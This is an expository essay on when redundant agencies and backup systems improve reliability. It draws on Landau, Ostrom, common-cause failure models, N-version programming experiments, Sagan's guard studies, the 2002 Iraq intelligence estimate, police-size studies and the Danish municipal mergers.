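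None of this strictly requires many decision centers, since one headquarters can order all the backups, as NASA did for Apollo. A reader made a similar point in reply to Acquisition Talk's post, which blames Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's budgeting system for eliminating duplication. The reader said McNamara had also given the country the nuclear triad of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, a very expensive form of redundancy.

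However, a headquarters that can order backups can also cancel them, as NASA did with the shuttle. If ten cities each pay for their own fire department, no single budget decision can close all ten. So formal independence can protect redundancy even though it does not create statistical independence.

### Wrongful action and wrongful inaction

An agency can fail by not doing what it should (wrongful inaction) or by doing what it should not (wrongful action). The rule that more agencies mean fewer failures accounts for only one of these. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993), Heimann extended Landau's theory to cover both and applied it to NASA before and after the accident.

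A simple calculation illustrates why this matters. Suppose that each of three independent agencies acts 10% of the time when it should not, and fails to act 10% of the time when it should. If any one of them may act alone, a wrongful action happens unless all three correctly hold back:

P(wrongful action) = 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

The chance of wrongful action rises from 10% to 27.1%. The chance of wrongful inaction falls to 0.1%, because all three agencies would have to stay idle when they should act. If all three must agree before anyone can act, the chance of wrongful action is 0.1% and the chance of wrongful inaction is 27.1%.

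| Rule | Wrongful action | Wrongful inaction |
|---|---|---|
| One agency decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three may act | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Adding agencies can make a government bolder or more cautious, depending on the rule for combining their decisions. Letting any one agency act alone reduces the chance that the government fails to act when it should, while requiring all of them to agree reduces the chance that it acts when it shouldn't. A majority rule reduces both errors, but reduces each one less than the rule that guards against it specifically.

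The best rule depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose that one planned shuttle launch in ten is unsafe, and that losing a shuttle is 100 times as bad as a needless delay. Under the error rates in the table, requiring all three reviewers to approve a launch does as much harm on average as 0.25 delays per planned launch, slightly less than the 0.31 under majority rule. If losing a shuttle were only 10 times as bad as a delay, the average harm would still be about 0.24 delays under unanimity, but only 0.05 under majority rule. The more disastrous a wrongful action is, the more it makes sense to give several people a veto.

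The *Challenger* launch was a wrongful action. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had warned about the O-rings and asked NASA to postpone. According to Landau and Chisholm, the warning never reached the official who made the final decision. The engineers had found the problem but could not stop the launch. Reviewers protect against wrongful action in the way the table describes only if the launch cannot go ahead without their consent.

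NASA was also under pressure to avoid the opposite error, delaying launches unnecessarily. When *Challenger* was lost, the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was investigating why NASA was not launching fast enough. The office cancelled the investigation the next day. Unnecessary delays are easy to see and complain about, while a risky launch often goes well and then looks like a good decision.

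Political institutions also make this choice. A federal law usually needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, which blocks good laws as well as oppressive ones. Where police forces have overlapping territories, any one of them can usually act alone. This makes a call for help less likely to go unanswered, but it exposes residents to the mistakes of every force that can stop or arrest them. Landau's arithmetic is therefore a better argument for overlapping emergency services than for overlapping powers to punish.

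### Rules as experiments

Elinor Ostrom applied similar reasoning to common-pool resources, such as fishing grounds, forests and irrigation systems, in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999). It is hard to keep people from using these resources, and whatever one person takes is no longer there for others. Many policy analysts believed that users would destroy such resources unless a central authority imposed rules, and that experts could work out the best rules for a whole region.

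Ostrom doubted that anyone could work this out. She divided the situation that users face into seven components, such as who may take part, what they may do, and what they know. Just five possible rules for each component would give 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations to compare (her text has 75,525, apparently a slip). In practice there are many more, since field researchers had found over 100 kinds of rules about what users may do. The effect of any combination also depends on the local environment and community. Ostrom and her colleagues had not found any particular rule that reliably went with good performance, although having no rule about who may use the resource went with poor performance.

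She concluded that every change of rules is an experiment that may fail. When a single authority governs a region, it tends to run each experiment on all of the region's resources. It can try a pilot program first, but usually to find one set of rules for everybody. One false assumption about how fish breed or how fishers will respond can then cause a very large disaster.

In a shorter essay, *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons*, Ostrom put numbers on the argument. She imagined a series of fisheries along a coast, where any change of policy has a one in ten chance of failing. If one agency regulates the whole coast, one change in ten fails everywhere. If three "genuinely independent" authorities each design their own rules, each still fails one time in ten, but all three fail together only one time in 1,000. (The essay prints 1/100, which is the answer for two authorities.)

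Dividing the coast makes it less likely that all the fisheries fail at once, but it does not lower the average amount of failure. On average, a tenth of the fisheries fail under either arrangement. The chance that at least one of the three fails rises to 27.1%, and with ten authorities it would be about 65%. Ostrom acknowledged that some local rules would still fail, and claimed only that a disaster across the whole region would become much less likely. Division is therefore worthwhile if a region can survive a local collapse but not a general one, although it does little for the people who depend on the fishery that collapsed.

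The three authorities are also not backups in Landau's sense. If the northern fishery collapses, the southern one may survive, but it does not feed the northern villages or restore their fish. Those villages benefit only if fish, money or knowledge can move between the two. Ostrom expected knowledge to spread because units in a polycentric system overlap, so users who hear that a rule has worked elsewhere can try it themselves. If local groups never communicated, each would have to learn by its own trial and error, and some would fail entirely. She also wanted large and small governments to be able to help each other when one fails, which is redundancy in the full sense.

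Ostrom added the condition that the systems be "relatively separable", meaning that what happens in one has little effect on the others. Fisheries do not always meet this condition. Scientists who favored uniform rules pointed out that lobsters range from Newfoundland to the Carolinas and that swordfish migrate from the Caribbean to Iceland. If one area protects a species and the next area catches it all, both may end up with nothing, and the calculation for independent authorities no longer applies. Ostrom listed this problem among the limits of purely local control, along with local tyrants, violent conflicts between groups, and poor access to scientific knowledge.

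The Maine lobster fishery shows how Ostrom thought local and larger authorities could work together. Groups of fishers called harbor gangs controlled who could fish from each harbor and set many of the day-to-day rules, which varied along the coast. The state protected breeding lobsters everywhere with laws such as a ban on catching females with eggs. When stocks were very low in the late 1920s and many local areas had trouble enforcing their rules, the state stepped in and threatened to close the fishery. Stocks had recovered by the late 1930s, though Ostrom does not separate the effect of the state's threats from other possible causes. The arrangement she favored let harbors experiment with rules whose effects were mostly local, while the state protected the breeding stock they all shared.

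## When does adding agencies fail to add reliability?

Landau's arithmetic holds only if agencies fail independently, and real agencies rarely do. Engineers found the same problem in aircraft, rockets and software, and worked out how much reliability backups still add when failures are not independent. In government, officials may also take less care because they know who their backups are.

### One cause, several failures

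On June 24, 1982, ash from a volcano clogged the engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 at 37,000 feet above the Indian Ocean, and all four failed within minutes. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how the plane glided, 80 nautical miles from land, until it dropped below the ash cloud. The engines then restarted, and the crew landed safely in Jakarta.

A 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine, so the other three serve as spares. Engineers considered all four failing on one flight so unlikely that airlines taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. If each engine failed independently on one flight in 10,000, all four would fail on one flight in 10 quadrillion. But that calculation leaves out any single cause that can stop all four engines at once.

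Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one cause makes several supposedly separate units fail together. The cause may also lie in the design. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course 39 seconds into its first flight and broke up. Its guidance computer and an identical backup had shut down within milliseconds of each other, because both produced a number too big for their software to handle. A backup with the same software can take over if a wire breaks in the first computer, but it has the same software mistakes.

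Separate units can also fail together because the same people work on them. After multiple engines failed on a three-engine Lockheed L-1011, investigators found that the same maintenance staff had checked all three engines and left the oil seals off each one. Airlines that fly twin-engine planes across wide oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

Jones points out in *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability* that a design defect can make two systems fail in the same way at different times. A spare part in a warehouse would survive an ash cloud, but it has the same defect as the part it replaces. Similarly, if ten counties adopt the same faulty flood model, each may discover the fault in a different year, and nobody may notice that they all made the same mistake.

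### The beta factor

The simplest way to include common causes in Landau's arithmetic is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each unit's failures comes from a cause that strikes all the units at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of n units fails with probability p, then:

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

In the earlier example, three agencies each miss contaminated water 10% of the time. If a fifth of these misses have a common cause, such as a bad batch of testing chemicals, the chance of a shared miss is βp = 0.02, and the chance that all three miss independently is 0.08³, or about 0.0005. The total chance that all three miss the contamination is about 2.05%, compared with 0.1% if they failed independently.

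| Agencies | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.000% |

The second agency still lowers the failure rate a lot and the third lowers it a little, but the rate never falls below βp, which is 2% here. The city would do better to keep two agencies and buy their chemicals from different suppliers. If that halved β to 0.1, two agencies would both fail 1.81% of the time, which is less often than any number of agencies would all fail with β at 0.2.

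Even a small β can greatly raise the probability that all units fail together when each unit is reliable. The lecture notes *Common Cause Failures* (2005) describe a system of ten components that each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 10⁻²⁰. If one failure in a hundred has a common cause (β = 0.01), the probability rises to about 10⁻⁴.

Real values of β are larger than that. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites hardware data that put β between 0.07 and 0.4, though he calls the data scanty. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, gives one failure in ten as typical and concludes that more than two or three identical units usually add little. These figures are for machines. Nobody seems to have measured β for government agencies, so the 0.2 above is only an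 illustration.

Littlewood also questions whether β stays constant as units improve. Better training might remove an agency's individual mistakes but not the shared ones. If training cut each agency's failure rate from 10% to 4% this way, common failures would remain at 2% and β would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. Each agency's own records would look much better, but the chance that all three fail together would hardly change.

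### Counting opinions that overlap

Many agencies produce estimates, such as next year's tax revenue or the height of a flood, and a government can average them. An average of n independent estimates is more precise than a single estimate because the errors partly cancel. If each estimate has variance σ² (a measure of how far it tends to stray), the average has variance σ²/n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger:

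σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The effective number is the number of independent estimates that would give an average of the same precision. Setting the two variances equal gives:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, nine agencies count as 9/5, or 1.8, independent ones. Adding agencies raises the effective number toward a limit of 1/ρ, so even a thousand agencies with ρ = 0.5 count as fewer than two. With ρ = 0.1, nine agencies count as five, and the limit is ten. A government that already has several estimates may therefore gain more from one based on different data than from a dozen more of the same kind.

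The formula describes the precision of an average, not the failure rate of a vote. Suppose three agencies are each wrong 10% of the time, and every pair has an error correlation of 0.5. The majority could be wrong as rarely as 5.5% of the time or as often as 14.5%, depending on how often all three err together. In the worst case, two agencies often err together while the third is right, and the majority does worse than a single agency. Predicting how a vote will perform requires knowing how often whole groups of agencies fail together, which cannot be determined from correlations between pairs.

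### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Identical backup programs share their design mistakes, so computer scientists proposed writing each version separately. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. Cost was a major obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Supporters expected different teams to make different mistakes, much as supporters of polycentric governance expect different cities to do.

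Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers wrote 27 versions of one program without working together, and the experimenters ran each version on a million test inputs. Each version was very reliable, but at least two failed on 1,255 of the inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two inputs. They rejected the assumption of independence for this program at the 99% confidence level.

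Their counts can also be used to estimate how much voting would have helped. A version picked at random failed on about 700 inputs in a million. If a vote fails whenever at least two of three versions fail, a vote among three versions picked at random would have failed on about 37, a 19-fold reduction. But if the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one input in a million, so an engineer who relied on the simple formula would have been far too confident.

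Proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. They drew the fairly modest conclusion that engineers should use the method with care and include dependent errors when they calculate reliability. According to Littlewood, experiments with many versions found dramatic gaps between the reliability that systems achieved and what independence would predict. Proponents could better defend diverse software by accepting the dependence and arguing that a nineteenfold improvement may still be worth paying for.

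Cost is becoming less of an objection to writing many versions of a program. The Shape of Code reports that programmers have started experimenting with this again because language models write programs so cheaply. But versions from the same model might share its mistakes.

Testing cannot easily show that a particular set of versions is independent. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. US aviation regulators, for instance, allow a safety-critical system one failure in a billion hours of use, or about 114,000 years. Engineers reach such figures on paper by multiplying the failure rates of redundant parts, so much of the claimed safety depends on an assumption of independence that nobody has been able to check.

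### Some problems are hard for everyone

The programs in the experiment could fail together even if the programmers never copied from each other. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained how in 1985, and Littlewood gives a clear account of their model. Of all the programs that people might write for a task, let θ be the share that would fail on a given input. An easy input has a θ near zero, while a hard one has a larger θ. For an aircraft's control software, landing in violent wind is a harder input than level flight in good weather, because programmers find it harder to work out the right response.

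The average of θ over all inputs is p, the chance that a typical program fails. The chance that two separately written programs both fail on the same input is the average of θ², which equals:

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies from input to input. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice joint failures are more frequent than p². When one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

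The model fits any group of people who work separately on the same problems. Suppose three laboratories test a city's water. Nine contamination cases in ten are ordinary, and each laboratory misses 5% of them. The other one in ten involves an unusual chemical, which each laboratory misses 55% of the time. Each laboratory misses 10% of cases overall, as in the earlier examples, and for any given case their errors are independent. All three still miss the contamination in about 1.7% of cases, which is 17 times the rate the simple formula gives.

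Decision centers may not be independent even if they leave each other alone. Ten city councils that never speak to each other will still struggle with the same rare events, such as a new disease or a new kind of fraud, which is when a government most needs a backup.

### Backups that work differently

Engineers respond with design diversity, in which backup units do the same job but have different designs. A manufacturer can keep its design teams apart and hope they choose different solutions, or it can require them to use different methods, such as different programming languages.

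Ordering teams to differ has a theoretical advantage. If methods A and B find different inputs hard, each has its own θ, and the chance that both fail becomes:

P(both fail) = p(A) × p(B) + Cov(θ(A), θ(B))

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods and negative if inputs hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose half of contamination is bacterial and half chemical. One test catches all the bacteria and misses 20% of the chemicals, and a second test does the reverse. Each misses 10% of cases, but a city that uses both misses none. Littlewood therefore concludes that forced diversity could in theory do better than independence.

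Downer is more skeptical about how independent designs can be in practice. Experiments suggest that diverse designs are safer than identical ones but less safe than independent ones would be. Designers with similar training and the same specification tend to produce similar solutions. Someone also has to decide which differences matter, and may choose the wrong ones. Engines from two manufacturers may look very different inside, but if both can withstand birds of up to 4 pounds, a 20-pound swan endangers both.

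Functional diversity goes further by having the units use different inputs. Some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, and US Navy navigators compare a ship's satellite position with its bearings to landmarks. The crew has good reason to trust the results when they agree, and knows something is wrong when they don't. But a violent storm can still disturb several instruments at once.

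For governments, this suggests that agencies protect each other best when they look at different evidence. A health department that counts hospital visits and a water utility that tests samples could each notice an outbreak that the other missed. A second health department that counted the same hospital visits would add much less.

### Extra units that cause accidents

An extra unit can make a system less reliable. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failed engine in ten explodes and destroys the plane. Adding engines makes it less likely that all of them stop, but more likely that one explodes. The chance of disaster is about 2.8% per flight with two engines and about 3.9% with four. Boeing applied the same reasoning with realistic numbers and concluded that its 777 was safer with two engines than with more.

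The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan applied this idea to organizations in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 11 attacks, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan warned that more guards might make the facilities less secure, for three reasons. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the passages in which he explains them.

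His first reason is common-mode error, in which a fault in one component disables all the others. In a guard force, such a fault is an insider who helps the attackers, and each new guard increases the chance of hiring one.

Guards may also shirk. Unlike backup engines, they know about each other, and each may relax in the belief that someone else will deal with any problem. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed the craft. The reviewers may instead have shared a blind spot, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and the crash alone is not enough evidence to distinguish the two explanations.

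Sagan's third reason is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. He applied it to the *Challenger* launch. The booster joint had two O-rings, one of them a backup. Four senior managers at the manufacturer at first supported a delay because of the cold, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup ring. The cold stiffened both rings, so the backup they relied on gave no protection. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that managers followed established rules under which they had gradually come to accept risky flights as normal.

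### How strong are Sagan's effects?

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that planners should not treat guards like spare parts, but he showed how much Sagan's numbers depend on one assumption about shirking. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Six guards are then completely useless. Bunn thought it more plausible that each addition multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or perhaps 0.95. If a force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, these assumptions give very different results:

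| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% |

A facility can keep adding guards without harm if shirking is mild, but two guards are better than five if it is severe. Bunn noted that no public data showed which assumption was right. He doubted the severe one because many facilities worldwide employ large guard forces, though their managers could be wrong about what works.

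Larger forces may also make individual guards better. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay and fight if they had a chance of winning. A large force can also require two people to be present for any critical task, which makes it harder for an insider to act alone. Bunn argued that one traitor is a disaster in a force of five guards but may make little difference in a force of 20. He proposed using mock attacks, which nuclear plants already had to undergo, to measure how well forces of different sizes perform.

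Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thought the pitfalls had received too much emphasis. He separated failures that spread from one unit to another from failures with a common external cause, and illustrated both with service records of airliner engines. A remedy for one kind may not work for the other. For example, a shield around each engine can stop shrapnel from one engine reaching another, but it doesn't protect either from volcanic ash.

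Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system in which officials keep hiring guards until they feel safe, and found support for two of Sagan's three problems. In the earlier conference version, Ghaffarzadegan starts with eight guards at facilities that need ten. Without any of Sagan's problems, hiring closes the gap. If infiltrators get in when hiring exceeds the managers' capacity to supervise, security improves for a while and then gets worse. Officials respond by hiring more guards, which makes infiltration easier.

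In the simulation, shirking alone wasted money but did not make security worse. On the model's assumptions, a facility would need about 17 guards to do the work of 10. Shirking did worsen the infiltration problem, because it led officials to hire more people. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security either, but it encouraged officials to open more risky facilities until the system had no slack left.

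The simulation contains no data from real guard forces, so it can only show what follows from its assumptions. One assumption is that shirking never reduces a guard's effectiveness below 55%, which largely rules out the collapse in Sagan's example. The simulation's most useful result is that hiring improved security again when managers' capacity to supervise grew along with the guard force.

### Agencies that leave the work to each other

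Landau treated an agency's failure rate as fixed. In "A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy" (2003), the political scientist Michael Ting modeled a political superior who decides how many agencies to assign to a task. Each agency then chooses how hard to work, based on its own preferences. An agency that cares about the result but dislikes the effort has a reason to leave the work to others, so several agencies can accomplish less than one.

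A simpler game, which is not Ting's, illustrates the problem. Suppose each agency gains ten times as much from a safe bridge as an inspection costs it, and one inspection by anyone is enough. A lone agency will always inspect. If several agencies decide separately and all reason alike, each skips the inspection just often enough that the others are indifferent between inspecting and not. The chance that nobody inspects is then 0.1 raised to the power n/(n − 1), where n is the number of agencies, which is 1% with two agencies, about 3% with three and nearly 8% with ten.

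*Redundancy and Reliability* similarly concludes that each new member of a team reduces everyone's effort, so a more redundant system can end up less reliable. This happens even when cost is not a constraint. In the bridge game, an obvious remedy is to make one agency responsible for the inspection and have the others check that it took place.

In Ting's model, redundancy can help a superior whose agencies do not share the superior's goals. It is less useful if even one agency does, since that agency might have done the job well alone and may do less when others are present. A mayor who distrusts the police department may therefore gain from adding a second investigator, but if the department is already committed, adding one may only weaken its sense of responsibility.

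### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

Many decision centers can make the same mistake, as the American intelligence agencies did when they assessed Iraq's weapons. In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted to authorize war, the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a document that gives their collective judgment and records dissents. Its main judgments were that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

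The Robb–Silberman report (2005), written by a commission that President George W. Bush appointed, concluded that U.S. intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The intelligence community included more than a dozen agencies, and several had their own analysts working on Iraq, but the analysts often relied on the same few sources.

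The claim that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories rested almost entirely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. He talked to German intelligence, which passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency. That agency sent about 100 reports of it to the rest of the intelligence community. The Germans did not let American intelligence officers question him directly. The commission concluded that he had made the story up. Because the reports all came from one man, their correlation was close to 1 and their effective number was about one.

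Some of the apparent confirmation came from another defector who described mobile facilities. The Defense Intelligence Agency had decided by May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it failed to withdraw his earlier report, which was still used in the estimate. The commission also criticized the daily briefings for senior officials because their repetition gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

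Analysts assessing chemical weapons relied heavily on satellite photographs of tanker trucks that they associated with weapons sites. They believed activity at the sites had increased. But satellites had also begun to photograph the sites more often, so some of the apparent increase may have come from the additional photographs. Every agency that used the photographs was exposed to the same error.

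The agencies disagreed more openly about the nuclear program. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes, and the CIA thought they were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium. The government's leading centrifuge experts, who worked at the Department of Energy, considered the tubes a poor fit for that purpose. The dimensions matched those of tubes Iraq already used for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted this analysis and also wrote that the evidence did not add up to a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons program.

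The Energy Department caught the error about the tubes because it had knowledge that the CIA lacked, which is the kind of independence that makes redundancy valuable. But most agencies sided with the CIA, and the estimate presented their view as its main judgment, with the dissents recorded alongside. An Army intelligence center that specialized in conventional weapons should have supported the dissenters, but it wrongly advised that the tubes were unsuitable for rockets.

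Both dissenting agencies were wrong about some things. The Energy Department still believed, on other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Neither agency dissented from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. On those subjects, neither had separate knowledge comparable to the Energy Department's expertise on centrifuges.

Shared sources were only part of the problem. The agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to repeat the mistake. Iraq had also obstructed inspectors for years, so missing evidence looked like successful concealment. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, Iraq was a hard input, a case where competent analysts were likely to err in the same direction even if they worked separately.

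Political pressure could also have acted as a common cause. The commission found no evidence that pressure had changed the agencies' judgments, but acknowledged that analysts worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage skepticism. It was not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, so its report leaves open how much the demand for a case against Iraq affected which doubts reached the people who decided on war.

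## Do places with many governing bodies perform better?

Serious failures of government are rare and hard to count, so most researchers have studied whether people get better or cheaper services where many bodies govern. The largest group of studies is about police. Around 1970, reformers wanted small American police departments to merge, and some proposed eliminating up to 90 percent of the agencies in metropolitan areas. *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* (Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker, 1976) pointed out that none of the major proposals cited evidence that larger departments did better. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues set out to collect evidence on whether they did.

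### Matched neighborhoods

The researchers surveyed residents of neighborhoods that were similar in income, housing, age and race but had different police departments. They matched the neighborhoods because a direct comparison of city and suburban police would mostly reflect differences in wealth and crime. *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) summarizes the results.

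The first study compared three small cities on the edge of Indianapolis with three adjacent neighborhoods that the Indianapolis police served. All six were white, middle-class areas of single-family houses. Each small city had 12,000 to 16,000 residents and 18 to 25 officers, while Indianapolis had more than 1,100 officers for nearly 500,000 people. The large department did no better on any measure. People in its neighborhoods were more often victims of crime, and they reported slower responses, less help and less follow-up.

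The researchers estimated that Indianapolis spent $10.72 per resident on policing the three neighborhoods, while the small cities spent $12.76, or 19% more. Because people in the small cities paid more but also got more, the researchers could not tell which departments were more efficient. The small departments spent a larger share of their budgets on patrol, while Indianapolis spent a larger share on detectives and supervisors.

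The study covered six areas but only one large department. If Indianapolis had a bad police chief, all three of its neighborhoods would suffer, and the comparison would make large departments look worse than they are. Studies in Grand Rapids and Nashville found the same pattern, which makes this problem less likely. In those studies, police also stopped residents at almost the same rate in each matched set of neighborhoods, so small departments were probably not winning favor by being lenient with local people.

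A larger study in 1972 covered 44 neighborhoods around St. Louis. The table gives the share of neighborhoods that did better than average on each measure, by the size of the department that served them:

| Measure | 10 officers or fewer (9 neighborhoods) | 11 to 76 officers (24 neighborhoods) | 436 or 2,200 officers (11 neighborhoods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer residents were victims of crime | 78% | 42% | 45% |
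| More residents received help from police | 33% | 67% | 36% |
| Fewer residents knew someone whom police had mistreated | 44% | 46% | 63% |
| More residents said police respond very rapidly | 33% | 79% | 9% |
| More residents rated the police outstanding | 44% | 67% | 9% |

Medium-sized departments did best on several measures, so the results do not support making departments as small as possible. Large departments did best on mistreatment. Some of the differences could be luck. On crime, seven of the nine neighborhoods with very small departments did better than average, compared with five of the 11 with large ones. If size made no difference, a gap at least that favorable to small departments would still occur about one time in six. The gap in response times between medium and large departments, 19 of 24 neighborhoods against one of 11, is much harder to explain by chance.

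Ostrom and Parks also reanalyzed a national survey after adding data on the police departments that served its respondents. Larger departments again had lower ratings and higher costs for the same level of service. They found no support for merging departments when they counted the departments in a metropolitan area per 100,000 residents, but some support, especially on cost, when they used the total number.

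Matching cannot remove every difference between places. People who care a lot about local policing may choose to live in a city with its own force, and they may also be more likely to lock their doors and call the police. Residents who elect their own city council may rate its police more generously, though this is less likely to affect their answers about crimes and response times than their general ratings.

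### Two villages and the Chicago police

The sharpest contrast came from Chicago. In *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, Ostrom and Whitaker asked whether police service would improve if Black neighborhoods controlled their own police. They compared Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, two poor suburban villages with Black residents and Black officials, with three similar neighborhoods inside the city.

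Each village had four to six full-time officers, some part-timers, and a police budget of about $40,000 a year. Full-time officers earned about $400 a month, roughly half a new Chicago patrolman's pay, and had little formal training. Police cars spent long periods out of service because repairs were so expensive. Chicago had more than 12,500 officers and gave recruits 31 weeks of training.

Village residents nevertheless reported service that was about as good or better. In the villages, 75% had not been victims of crime in the past year, compared with 74% in the Chicago neighborhoods. In the villages, 46% agreed that police treat everyone equally, compared with 18% in Chicago. Villagers also reported faster responses, but this difference is uncertain because only 30 had called the police and could answer that question.

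Chicago spent over 14 times as much on policing each neighborhood as each village spent on its own force. Whitaker and colleagues later described this as a difference per resident, but the original figures are for whole neighborhoods. If the Chicago neighborhoods had more people than the villages, the gap per resident was smaller.

Some of the villages' savings also had drawbacks. Their best officers often left for better-paid jobs nearby. One village had long been known as a speed trap, and traffic fines had paid for most of its police department until shortly before the study. The Cook County sheriff provided laboratory work and investigations, whose costs did not appear in the village budgets. The study is therefore better evidence for combining small patrol forces with a large specialist agency than for small departments on their own.

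Ostrom and Whitaker recommended letting neighborhoods in large cities create their own police forces, while citywide agencies kept the laboratories, communications, records and specialized investigations. Officers learn about a street by patrolling it often, and a bigger organization adds little to that. A crime laboratory needs expensive equipment and trained staff, so its cost per case falls as it handles more cases.

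### Eighty metropolitan areas

The group then studied how police agencies divided the work in 80 metropolitan areas across 31 states. Each area had fewer than 1.5 million people and lay within a single state, so the study left out the biggest cities. In these areas, 1,454 agencies provided patrol, traffic control or criminal investigation. In *Policing Metropolitan America*, Ostrom (1977) used the results to challenge the belief that so many agencies must waste effort and interfere with each other.

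Police departments with 10 or fewer officers assigned almost all of them to patrol, while those with more than 150 assigned 56% on average. At 10 p.m., a typical department with 5 to 10 officers had one officer on patrol for fewer than 2,400 residents, compared with one for more than 4,200 in a typical large department. But the researchers had not measured whether the extra patrols made people safer, and Ostrom warned against concluding that small departments protect people better.

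Agencies shared the more specialized work. Across all 80 areas, only 83 organizations did crime laboratory analysis, and nearly half of them were state agencies. Small departments left most homicide cases to the county, according to *Patterns of metropolitan policing*, and most areas had a single pretrial jail that all the local agencies used. In a later analysis, Ostrom and Parks found that the most efficient areas had many patrol agencies but few suppliers of services such as laboratory work and radio communications. Sharing saves money, but a laboratory that mislabels evidence can damage cases in every town that sends it samples.

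Agencies that covered the same territory rarely duplicated one another. A town force might patrol from 8 a.m. to midnight and leave the other hours to the county sheriff, and state police usually took the freeways. Ostrom and colleagues called the remaining duplication negligible. This was a good answer to critics who complained of waste, but it made the study a poor test of Landau's theory, which favors some duplication. In emergencies, the agencies came closer to his idea of overlap, with about nine in ten patrol agencies giving help outside their territory or receiving it.

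### The Danish mergers

Comparisons between places can mislead because places partly choose their own structure. A town with money trouble may merge with its neighbor, and a rich suburb may break away from a poor city. If merged towns are in debt, the debt may have caused the merger.

Denmark created a better test in 2007, when the national government required municipalities to have at least 20,000 inhabitants. As Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and Serritzlew, in *The organization of the local welfare state*, explain, 239 of the 271 municipalities merged into 66 larger ones, and 32 stayed as they were. Researchers can compare how the two groups changed:

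effect of merging = (change in merged municipalities) − (change in unmerged municipalities)

For example, if spending per resident rose 5% in the merged municipalities and 8% in the others, the method would estimate that the mergers reduced spending growth by three percentage points. This comparison removes the effect of national trends, such as a recession, that affect both groups equally. The estimate is wrong if spending in the two groups would have grown at different rates even without the mergers.

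Municipal mergers reduced administrative costs by about 10% after five years. Administration was about a tenth of local spending, so the saving was roughly 1% of the total. *Jurisdiction Size and Local Government Policy Expenditure* (Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and colleagues, 2016) examined the rest of the budget and found no overall effect. Merged municipalities spent less on administration and roads but more on services for job seekers, and spending on schools, childcare and care for the elderly did not depend on size. Carrying out the mergers also cost money.

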